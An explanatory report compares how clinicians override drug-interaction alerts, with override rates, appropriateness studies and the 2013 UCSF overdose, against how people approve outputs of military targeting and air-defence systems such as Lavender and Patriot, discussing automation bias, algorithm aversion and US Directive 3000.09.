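# Why clinicians override drug alerts while weapon supervisors seem to approve almost everything

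## What does human review involve in prescribing and in weapon use?

In human review, software produces a judgement about a case and a person decides whether it takes effect. Hospitals use human review when prescribing software warns a doctor that two drugs may interact, and armed forces use it when software proposes a target or an air-defence system prepares to fire. Clinicians dismiss most of the warnings they see. Accounts from weapon systems are fewer and much less certain, but they describe people approving nearly everything the machine proposes.

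### Prescribing

When prescribing, a doctor first opens the patient's electronic record, picks a drug and sets a dose. The software then compares that drug with the others on the patient's list, using a database of known interactions. If it finds a match, it shows a drug-interaction alert that describes the interaction and the harm it might cause. Often the alert also advises the doctor to monitor the patient, change a dose or stop one of the drugs.

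The doctor can then cancel the order, change it or continue with it. If the doctor continues, many systems prompt for a reason, which can be chosen from a menu or typed in. A pharmacist may see the same kind of alert when dispensing the drug, so the doctor's decision is not always the last check.

The database also grades each interaction by severity. For *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, Biady, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed 20 doctors and pharmacists screenshots of the 20 most frequent alerts in an Australian teaching hospital. All 20 alerts were graded "major-contraindicated", the database's label for two drugs that patients should not take together. One hospital pharmacist said that the word "Major" starts to count for less when every message carries it.

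For each screenshot, participants chose whether to follow the advice, override it or look for more information. General practitioners were the most likely to follow the advice, hospital pharmacists to override it, and community pharmacists to look for more information. Each group had only four to six members, and nobody was treating a real patient, so the study is a better guide to how clinicians reason about alerts than to how often they dismiss them.

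Their reasoning was often specific to the case. One hospital doctor explained that prochlorperazine, an anti-nausea drug, is part of the hospital's standard protocol after surgery. Several drugs of this kind can lengthen the QT interval, a portion of the heart's electrical cycle, which in rare cases causes a fatal heart rhythm. An alert about this risk therefore appears almost daily for patients on a routine combination, and "we just click past", the doctor said. A general practitioner described the frustration of replacing the drug that triggered the alert, then seeing the alert come up again.

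An alert of this kind is a warning, a machine output that objects to an action a person has already chosen. Overriding it means acting against it, in this case by continuing with the order. It is hard to tell from the click alone what the doctor was thinking. The general practitioner who was frustrated by repeat alerts also told Biady and colleagues about being willing to continue a drug combination the patient was already taking, and then to consider repeating the electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. If the alert had advised monitoring, that doctor would have overridden it and still followed its advice.

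How much an alert demands of the clinician depends on its type:

- An interruptive alert stops the work until the clinician responds, though one click may be response enough.
- A passive alert appears somewhere on the screen and requires no response. A clinician who ignores it leaves no click for researchers to count.
- A hard stop blocks the order. The clinician cannot dismiss it alone and must either change the order or get someone else's permission.

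AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on a US government patient-safety site, recommends interruptive alerts only for severe drug interactions, to limit alert fatigue. The primer describes this as busy clinicians becoming less sensitive to warnings because they receive so many, most of them clinically unimportant. They may then ignore the few that matter.

### The targeting cell

A targeting cell is a team of analysts and officers who work out what a force should strike. Militaries publish little about the screens and checklists these teams use, so only an outline of the procedure is public. Software combines data from sensors and intelligence files, searches it for people or objects that fit a target description, and produces a list of candidates, usually ranked by priority. An analyst examines a candidate and approves or rejects it. Approved candidates go to a commander, who decides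 whether to attack.

Software of this type is a decision-support system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) adopts a definition in which such a system can suggest solutions that a human expert then accepts or rejects. Its main American example is the Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision and machine learning for target identification. The paper reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand support staff. According to press reports cited in the paper, Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes during the 2026 war against Iran, work that had once taken hours or days. These figures measure staffing and speed, not how many candidate targets the analysts turned down.

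Each candidate is a recommendation, a machine output that proposes an action for a person to approve. If the software marks a truck as a missile launcher but the analyst decides it is a farm vehicle, the analyst overrides the recommendation and the truck is removed from the list.

The word "override" therefore covers two acts with opposite effects. A doctor who overrides a warning gives the drug, while an analyst who overrides a recommendation to strike prevents the strike, or at least withholds approval for it. Interpreting an override rate, the share of machine outputs that people override, therefore requires knowing whether those outputs were warnings or recommendations.

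### Supervised air defence

Air defence allows less time for decisions, and the machine can do more of the work. The US Army's Patriot is a ground-based missile-defence system, and the US Navy's Aegis does a similar job aboard ships. Both use radar to follow objects in the air. The record of each object is called a track, and the crew or the system must classify it as friendly, hostile or unknown before anyone fires. The evidence includes the object's position and speed, its electronic emissions, and its reply to an automatic radio query known as Identification Friend or Foe.

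*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the division of labour between operator and system varies by mode in Patriot and Aegis. In Patriot's manual mode, the operator evaluates each track and assigns its identity. In automatic identification mode, the system assigns the identity. In semi-automatic engagement mode, the system also identifies and ranks threats, but a person must order the shot. In automatic engagement mode, the system fires at any threat that meets preset conditions, and a person can halt the engagement. Aegis has close equivalents of these modes. It also has a setting that removes tracks from the display when they meet preset criteria for false returns, such as weather clutter. The crew cannot review a track that the system has wrongly removed.

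If the crew does nothing, the equipment holds fire in semi-automatic mode but launches the missile in automatic mode, so inaction counts as consent only in automatic mode. The crew may have little time to act. Army guidance from 2002, which Kahn and colleagues quote in their 2024 brief, describes the time for engagement decisions against ballistic missiles as "very limited".

The table compares the automatic mode with the other two kinds of review.

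| Setting | Who acts first | Machine's output | Easiest response | Time for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction alert (interruptive) | The clinician chooses a drug | A warning with a severity level | Continue with the order | No fixed limit, but the alert interrupts other work |
| Targeting cell | The software names a person or object | A recommendation to approve or reject | Probably to approve, though interfaces are mostly secret | Varies; in dispute for Lavender, an Israeli system |
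| Air defence, automatic mode | The system classifies a track and starts to engage | An engagement already under way | Do nothing, and the system fires | Very short against a ballistic missile |

Writers on military AI classify these arrangements by the person's position relative to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, such as the targeting cell or semi-automatic air defence, nothing happens until a person acts. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, such as automatic engagement, the machine acts unless a supervisor stops it. An ordinary drug alert fits neither description well, because the machine proposes nothing and the clinician remains free to proceed.

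Officials do not always use "human in the loop" in this sense. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story of June 2026, quotes revised US targeting doctrine that defines a human-in-the-loop system as one where "a human initiates actions". The doctrine contrasts this with future systems in which AI would initiate actions and people would monitor them. An analyst who approves a target that software has found is in the loop by the usual definition, but it is hard to say that the analyst initiated anything. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but did not specify how much of the decision that human makes.

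### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on the subject is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Its central rule is that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The rule does not require a person to approve every shot. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets, once someone has activated it, without further intervention by an operator, and it sets conditions for building and fielding such systems.

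The conditions require an interface that trained operators can understand, that gives transparent feedback on the system's status and that provides clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Most autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this senior review in cases of urgent military need.

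Two exemptions from senior review cover much of what is described above. The first is for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A group can be a particular formation of tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too broad. The second is for operator-supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attack, provided that they fire at materiel targets (equipment, not people). Patriot and Aegis do roughly this against incoming missiles.

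The semi-autonomous exemption depends on the operator making a real selection. A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if software finds, tracks and prioritises possible targets, so long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select. If the operator gives only nominal approval, without examining the case, the weapon keeps its classification but in practice works like an autonomous one. Witnesses raised a similar concern in September 2026, when they told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

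Target-recommendation software may fall outside the directive. The text excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and a program that lists possible targets for a planning team does not fire a weapon. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to cue potential targets to operators. Whether the directive covers a given program therefore seems to depend on whether officials treat it as part of a weapon or as an office tool, and the directive does not specify which applies to software like Maven.

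The directive also does not settle what "appropriate" means. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, observed that the 2023 revision again did not clarify the phrase. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the wording was unchanged from the previous version and that the phrase has been central to the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. A flexible standard is useful because a crew facing a missile cannot deliberate for as long as an analyst studying a building. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and does not specify what evidence a reviewer must look at, so an outside observer would struggle to tell when a unit had fallen short of the standard.

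The Department of Defense also considers the consequences of not firing. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, and it "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". An operator who rejected every recommendation would avoid wrongful strikes but would be useless to the force.

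These rules may already be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Secretary of War (the current title of the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, or until about September 2026, to update the directive.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It produces errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. A doctor makes an error of omission by wrongly assuming that two drugs are safe together because no alert appeared. In the 2024 brief, Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office as an example of commission. Managers there trusted a faulty accounting system despite substantial contrary evidence, and 736 people who ran local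 branches were wrongfully prosecuted as a result.

Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. Both this term and automation bias refer to errors, so agreeing or disagreeing with the machine is not enough for either to apply. Neither applies, for example, to a doctor who overrides an irrelevant alert or an analyst who approves a correctly identified target after checking it.

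The usual military example of algorithm aversion is the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. In the 2026 paper, Kahn and colleagues write that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output and substituted their own judgement. The 2024 brief, which has the same lead author, gives a slightly different account, in which the crew did not seem to recognise the information and reported a descending military aircraft when the system showed a climbing civilian one. The case is an example of algorithm aversion only if the crew understood the system's output and rejected it, as in the 2026 account.

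## How often do clinicians override drug-interaction alerts, and are they right to?

Clinicians override about four in five drug-interaction alerts on average. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) searched five databases, included 44 studies of how clinicians respond to these alerts, and estimated a pooled override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). The paper is an unreviewed preprint, submitted to a journal in November 2025.

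The confidence interval is for the average override rate across studies. Rates in individual studies vary much more, from 55.4% to 95.7%, so the pooled rate is a poor guide to any particular hospital. Judging whether the clinicians were right to override is harder, and published estimates of how often they were right range from almost always to almost never.

### What the override rates count

University Hospitals Leuven, in Belgium, reserves its strongest alerts for interactions that a panel of its doctors and pharmacists considers "very severe". To continue after one, a prescriber must type a justification and confirm it with a password. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, counted 38,409 of these alerts between January 2019 and January 2021 and found that prescribers still overrode 88.2% of them.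 The hospital recorded more than 4.2 million prescriptions in that time, so there was less than one very severe alert per hundred prescriptions, though prescribers also saw pop-ups for a milder grade of interaction.

A much larger count comes from a hospital in Hamilton, Canada. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (Schneider, Punjani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hospital's records contained 850,672 medication alerts for 2023, or about 2,300 a day, and that staff overrode 98% of them. The count includes medication alerts of every kind, and pharmacists saw the largest share. The override rate was a by-product of the study, which tested whether the hospital's records were accurate enough for research. The team looked for 65 overridden alerts in patients' charts and found 57, and the override record was correct for all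 57.

Acceptance rates can be even lower. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. The clinicians received 326,203 drug-interaction and drug-allergy alerts and accepted fewer than 1% of them. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% and doctors 0.2%.

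| Study | Alerts counted | Override rate | Limits on comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Sullivan and colleagues | Interaction alerts, pooled across published studies | 79.8% | Single studies range from 55.4% to 95.7% |
| Van De Sijpe and colleagues | 38,409 "very severe" interaction alerts at one Belgian hospital | 88.2% | Leaves out critically ill patients |
| Schneider and colleagues | 850,672 medication alerts at one Canadian hospital | 98% | Mixes all alert types; pharmacists saw the most |
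| Ancker and colleagues | 326,203 interaction and allergy alerts at New York clinics | Over 99% | Combines two alert types |

Override statistics can also count one decision several times. For the typical clinician in New York, 31.8% of drug alerts were repeats, meaning that the clinician had already received the same alert for the same patient that year. A doctor may decide once that a long-standing combination is acceptable, then override the alert each time it appears. An override rate near 100% could therefore mean that clinicians have stopped reading the alerts, or that the software keeps showing them alerts they have already considered.

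### Were the overrides correct?

Researchers judge whether an override was correct by reviewing the case afterwards. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts and described the usual method. A research team first writes criteria for each type of alert, drawing on guidelines, earlier papers and clinical experience. Pharmacists, doctors or nurses then read the reason the prescriber gave, check it against the patient's chart, and classify the override as appropriate or inappropriate.

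Reviewers within a study tend to agree. The studies reported kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But a high kappa shows only that the reviewers applied the same criteria in the same way. A team with different criteria could judge the same case differently and have an equally high kappa.

Estimates of how often overrides are appropriate vary widely. In their abstract, Poly and colleagues give a range of 0% to 95% for the share of interaction overrides that reviewers judged appropriate. The upper figure looks like a mistake, because the highest value in their table and discussion is 84%. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. If clinicians override 80 of every 100 alerts, the number of inappropriate overrides could be anywhere from fewer than 3 to more than 70.

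Extreme results are less common than the range suggests. Seven of the studies in the 2020 review give a single figure for the share of interaction overrides that were appropriate. In five of them the share is between 62% and 84%, and in the other two it is 0% and 12%. The 0% comes from an intensive-care study of overrides for which clinicians had chosen the reason "inaccurate warning". Those overrides may not resemble overrides in general, so the figure is weak evidence of how often clinicians are wrong.

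The 12% figure is harder to discount. It comes from a study of outpatient prescribing from 2009 to 2011. Another study covered primary care in the same years, and several researchers worked on both. Both found that clinicians overrode about 60% of interaction alerts, but reviewers judged 68.2% of those overrides appropriate in the second study, compared with 12% in the first. A real difference in prescribing quality seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. Most of it probably comes from which cases were reviewed and what counted as an acceptable reason for overriding.

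The standard for judging overrides matters especially when the doctor gives the common reason "will monitor". The heart drugs verapamil and digoxin can interact dangerously, so a doctor who prescribes both needs to check the patient's digoxin level. Suppose the doctor overrides the alert, promises to monitor and then orders no test. A reviewer who assesses the stated reason would call the override appropriate, while one who looks for the test result would not. Poly and colleagues note that they had no confirmation that prescribers who gave such reasons had monitored the patient.

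The Leuven hospital has the best-documented case of mostly justified overrides. Its pharmacists routinely check overrides of very severe alerts and write to the treating doctor if they see a problem. They reviewed 14,320 overrides during the study and made a recommendation in 453 cases, or 3.2%. In the other 96.8%, the pharmacist judged the interaction irrelevant or the override justified. The 3.2% figure matches the low end of O'Sullivan's range and may be its source.

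Van De Sijpe and colleagues also explained why so many of the alerts were false. Almost half concerned a newer type of oral blood thinner prescribed around the same time as another blood thinner, usually a form of heparin. Taking both can cause serious bleeding. But the software looked for any interacting drug within seven days before or after the new prescription. A doctor who stopped heparin injections on Monday and started tablets on Tuesday would get the alert, although the patient would never take the two together. When pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides of alerts about these blood thinners, they found both drugs still prescribed together in only 88.

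Another third of the alerts were for pairs of drugs that lengthen the QT interval, the heart-rhythm risk described earlier. The software did not use the patient's QT measurement, so it raised the alert whether or not the interval was long.

The 3.2% probably understates the prescribers' mistakes. The pharmacists checked only after the prescriber had overridden the alert, so a doctor who had already noticed and corrected an error would not have needed a recommendation. The pharmacists also reviewed about 23 of these overrides a day, six days a week, as one task within a half-time post. Since they passed 97% of them, they may have missed errors for the same reasons that prescribers do. Still, doctors accepted 79.2% of their recommendations, which suggests that the pharmacists' objections were usually sound.

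### Do mistaken overrides harm patients?

Few researchers have tracked what happened to patients afterwards. Only five of O'Sullivan's 44 studies assessed clinical outcomes, and only five of the 23 in the 2020 review compared harm after appropriate and inappropriate overrides.

One of those five studies followed intensive-care patients in 2016 and 2017 and counted definite and potential adverse drug events. Poly and colleagues report 11.4 events per 100 inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts and 2.0 per 100 appropriate ones. Across all the alert types in the study, the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one (odds ratio 6.14, 95% confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71).

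The difference suggests that reviewers' judgements reflect danger to patients, but it does not show that the overrides caused the events. Doctors may accept riskier combinations for sicker patients, who are more likely to suffer harm anyway. Reviewers may also be more likely to call an override a mistake when they can see from the chart that the patient was harmed.

Patients can still be harmed after an appropriate override. Reviewers in that study judged 82% of interaction overrides appropriate. At the reported rates, 100 overrides would lead to about 1.6 events among the 82 appropriate ones and 2.1 among the other 18. Over two-fifths of the events would therefore follow overrides that the reviewers considered appropriate, which is to be expected when every available treatment carries some risk.

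### Two accounts of alert fatigue

If many overrides are correct, a high override rate is weak evidence that clinicians have stopped paying attention. The usual explanation is still alert fatigue, and according to AHRQ PSNet, research consistently finds that this fatigue grows with exposure to alerts. Ancker and colleagues point out that the term covers two mechanisms.

The first explanation is cognitive overload, in which a clinician receives more information than they have time or attention to sort and misses relevant alerts among the rest. The remedy would be fewer uninformative alerts or less demanding work. The second is desensitisation, in which a clinician responds to an alert when it is new but gradually learns to disregard it as it repeats. In that case, it might help to retire old alerts or change how they look. A clinician could suffer from both, but they should produce different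 patterns. Overload should be worst for clinicians with the most alerts or the most complicated patients. With desensitisation, clinicians should accept many alerts at first and fewer as the months pass.

The New York records allowed a test of each. Besides the drug alerts, they included 1,266,325 clinical reminders, which are prompts about recommended care such as vaccinations and cancer screening. Clinicians accepted about a fifth of these reminders, enough to reveal patterns. They accepted drug alerts so rarely that the estimates for those were much less certain.

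The results on overload were mixed. Clinicians who saw more patients or had more appointments were no less likely to accept reminders. But the likelihood of acceptance fell by 30% with each additional reminder per appointment, and by 10% with each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. For drug alerts, the estimated effect of repeats was similar in size, but it was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for other factors.

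Causation may partly run the other way. A clinician who ignores a flu vaccine reminder is likely to see it again at the patient's next visit, so a low acceptance rate can itself produce more reminders and more repeats. The researchers treated repeated alerts as a sign of overload because they carry little new information and still take effort to dismiss. But the finding on repeats also fits desensitisation, since a clinician who disregards an alert on its fifth appearance could equally have become used to it.

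To test for desensitisation, the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders for at least six months each, using monthly acceptance rates from 46 clinicians. Acceptance did not decline over time, which is evidence against desensitisation to those six reminders. The researchers did not test drug alerts, which a doctor may have been dismissing for years. In an earlier study that the paper cites, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did decline, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

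Researchers rarely specify what would count as alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews that reported figures on alerts. Only one gave explicit criteria for deciding whether fatigue is present, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. That assumes that more alerts mean more fatigue, which itself needs to be tested. Only three of the 22 reviews reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

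Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates across different kinds of alert. A clinician who has tuned out altogether should override every kind at a similar rate, relevant or not. They discuss the outpatient study with the 12% figure, where override rates differed widely by type, and interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. They think those prescribers may have underestimated interaction alerts in particular, perhaps because the alerts were badly designed.

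The Leuven figures look more like general inattention. Pharmacists there objected to about 1% of the overrides for the main group of blood thinners, but to 12.6% of those for two common statins combined with certain antibiotics. The statin alert was far more likely to matter, yet prescribers overrode it almost as often, 86.6% of the time compared with 92.4% for the blood thinner alert. The pharmacists still accepted most of the statin overrides, so overriding was usually harmless there too.

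In a survey at the hospital, which only about one doctor in ten answered, 88.4% of respondents still rated the interaction alerts moderately useful or better, and 48.6% said that an alert had led them to change a prescription in the previous three months. They disagreed about which alerts were worth having. The blood-thinner alert was the least useful according to 56 respondents and the most useful according to 53.

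Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has yet validated this measure, but it would at least distinguish a clinician whose attention has declined from one who correctly dismissed most alerts from the start.

### The 2013 antibiotic overdose at UCSF

The best-known example of a correct drug alert being dismissed is a 2013 error at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Robert Wachter, UCSF's chief of hospital medicine, made the error the core of his book *The Digital Doctor*. He told UCSF (2015) that the hospital gave a child 39 antibiotic pills at one time when the correct dose was one. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015), a physician's commentary on the book, gives the number as 38½. The alerts concerned the size of the dose,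 not an interaction, but they interrupted the same kind of ordering process.

The patient was a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease who had come in for a routine colonoscopy. According to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016), he was due to take a single dose of Septra, a common antibiotic, that evening. The magazine attributes the overdose to one wrong number typed into a field. Wachter gives a slightly different explanation in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015). He says the numbers were right, but a variable the software used to calculate the dose was wrong, and the people looking at the order missed it.

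The Hospitalist reports that the software's safety checks flagged the excessive dose each time, and that each time a person decided to keep it. According to AHRQ PSNet, the doctor who placed the order did this partly because colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts".

The order then went to an automated system, which produced the pills in sealed, barcoded packets. The radio programme The World (2016) describes what happened at the bedside. The nurse, who had worked at the hospital for ten months, thought 39 pills seemed like a lot. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided against it. When she scanned the first packet, the system showed that 39 was the intended dose. She wondered whether the boy was part of a research programme, and gave him the pills. Hours later he had a major seizure and stopped breathing. He survived, and the hospital's investigation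 found many faults in its systems.

AHRQ PSNet treats the case mainly as an example of alert fatigue, whereas The Hospitalist suggests that the dose went through because everyone trusted the electronic record. Both explanations can be true, since the staff discounted the record's warnings but trusted the order it contained.

The advice to the doctor also complicates the idea of desensitisation, because clinicians can learn from colleagues to disregard alerts without first seeing hundreds of irrelevant ones themselves. A new doctor who follows such advice from the first day will have a high override rate that never changes. Ancker tested for desensitisation by looking for a fall in acceptance after an initial peak, and Ray's proposed measure also depends on a decline, so neither would detect this habit.

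The doctor rejected a correct warning, which fits the definition of algorithm aversion. The nurse made the opposite mistake, an example of automation bias, when she correctly suspected an error but dropped her suspicion after the scanner confirmed the dose.

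## What is known about how often people reject a weapon system's output?

How often people reject a weapon system's output is largely unknown. Hospital software records each override, so researchers can count them. For weapons, the public must rely mainly on testimony from officers and on inquiries into accidents. Both suggest that people rarely override the systems, but neither gives a rate.

Kahn and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence on how militaries interact with AI as limited. Even so, governments have begun to treat automation bias as something they should prevent. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training to reduce it. A United Nations working text of May 2025 calls for states to "detect, correct or mitigate" it. To detect automation bias, a military would need some record of how often its operators accept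 wrong outputs.

Public cases are also a skewed sample. Journalists or investigators may look into a bad recommendation if an officer approved it and people died, but outsiders are unlikely to hear of one that an officer rejected, because there was no strike to investigate. Published cases therefore probably make approval look more automatic than it is, though nobody can estimate by how much without the missing records.

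### Lavender

The best-known testimony concerns Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, published on 3 April by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the army had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn's summary of the article, all six had served during the Gaza offensive and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

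The officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army relied almost completely on Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 people. According to Fortune (2024), the military had previously allowed such assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative.

According to a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists. It did not require them to check thoroughly why the software had chosen a person or to examine the raw intelligence behind the choice. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure that the person was male.

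At that pace, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Speed seems to have been part of the purpose. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* says the program was meant to remove the "human bottleneck" in assessing intelligence about possible targets.

Truthdig also quotes the article's estimate that Lavender made "errors" in approximately 10% of cases, and the officers reportedly knew this. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. Checking the target's sex would have caught very few of them. Any man the software had wrongly linked to Hamas would pass, so the override rate would mostly measure how often Lavender had marked women.

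The same figure also makes a high approval rate harder to interpret. If nine names in ten were correct by the army's own standard, a reviewer who caught every error would still have approved 90% of the list. The worrying part of the testimony is how little the officers examined, which an approval count alone would not show.

According to Common Dreams, one source, whom Abraham calls B., told him that the officers checked the machine for mistakes in the beginning but later came to rely on it. The remark does not establish why the checking stopped. B.'s team may have grown more confident as the checks turned up few mistakes, but the workload or an instruction from above could also have led them to stop.

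The Israeli military disputes the account, according to a news article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI. The military rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said its rules require analysts to confirm each target's identity through "independent examinations". The previous November, it had acknowledged using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace".

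The military's reply is about its rules, while the officers mostly described what they did. An army can require independent examinations and still have analysts who spend 20 seconds on each one. But the accounts conflict on whether officers had to look at the underlying intelligence at all, unless the military counts a very brief look as an independent examination.

Kahn and colleagues offer a different interpretation in a footnote. They think the early reports were probably wrong that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They cite Dwoskin's December 2024 account in The Washington Post.

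The confidence level is presumably how sure the army must be that someone is a militant before treating that person as a target. If commanders lower it, the list grows and tends to include more people who are not militants. If so, commanders made the main decision before any analyst saw a name. An analyst who approved the list knowing that about one name in ten was wrong might have been carrying out that decision without much trust in the software. The approval would then reflect a deliberate policy of accepting errors rather than automation bias.

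The footnote is too brief to overturn the testimony. Kahn and colleagues base the correction on a single newspaper account and say the controversy is beyond the scope of their paper, which concerns an experiment with military cadets. Elsewhere they say that standard procedures might instruct operators to follow recommendations without critical thinking. If the officers' account is accurate, the army's sweeping approval came close to doing that.

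The testimony is reasonable evidence that some officers made very short checks early in the war. But it comes from only six people, so it cannot establish how common this was across the army or how many names anyone rejected.

### The Tornado, March 2003

The evidence about Patriot is older and much firmer. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Investigators had access to wreckage and statements from the people involved.

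Patriot was used in that war to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. Patriot crews could still defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The official British account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The ground crew had checked the aircraft's Identification Friend or Foe equipment before engine start and found it working. On the way home, the aircrew confirmed its switches were set correctly. The pilot then began to descend towards the airfield.

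A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado appeared on its radar. The screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading directly towards the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide. The battery queried the aircraft's identity and got no reply. The track now met all the criteria for a hostile missile, and the crew fired, instantly killing both men in the Tornado.

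The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry identified eight contributory factors. Several of them explain why the crew had so little reason to doubt the screen:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. They were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land.
- The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
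- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and it lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have revealed a friendly aircraft.
- The crew's training had concentrated on generic threats and had paid little attention to false alarms.

According to the Ministry of Defence, the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

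The American investigation gave more weight to the aircraft's faulty equipment. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, reports that US Central Command blamed that fault for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules but judged the rules too weak to protect friendly aircraft.

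The battery queried the aircraft before the crew fired, but this was a poor check. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted identification system performed "very poorly" throughout the war, as it had in many training exercises. A missing reply was therefore weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile, though the crew may not have known this.

### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders stopped trusting Patriot to fire unsupervised. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, describes their response in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. The commanders apparently wanted a "second look" at each engagement. This amounted to overriding every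 engagement in advance, and it shows that at least some people responsible for Patriot were willing to restrain it.

On 2 April, US Navy Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. At battalion headquarters, the tactical director, the officer supervising the engagement, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

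According to Hawley, the director only wanted the launchers prepared. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either had not known this or had forgotten it under pressure. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it neared the missile's expected position. There was no missile, but the seeker found White's aircraft, and White was killed.

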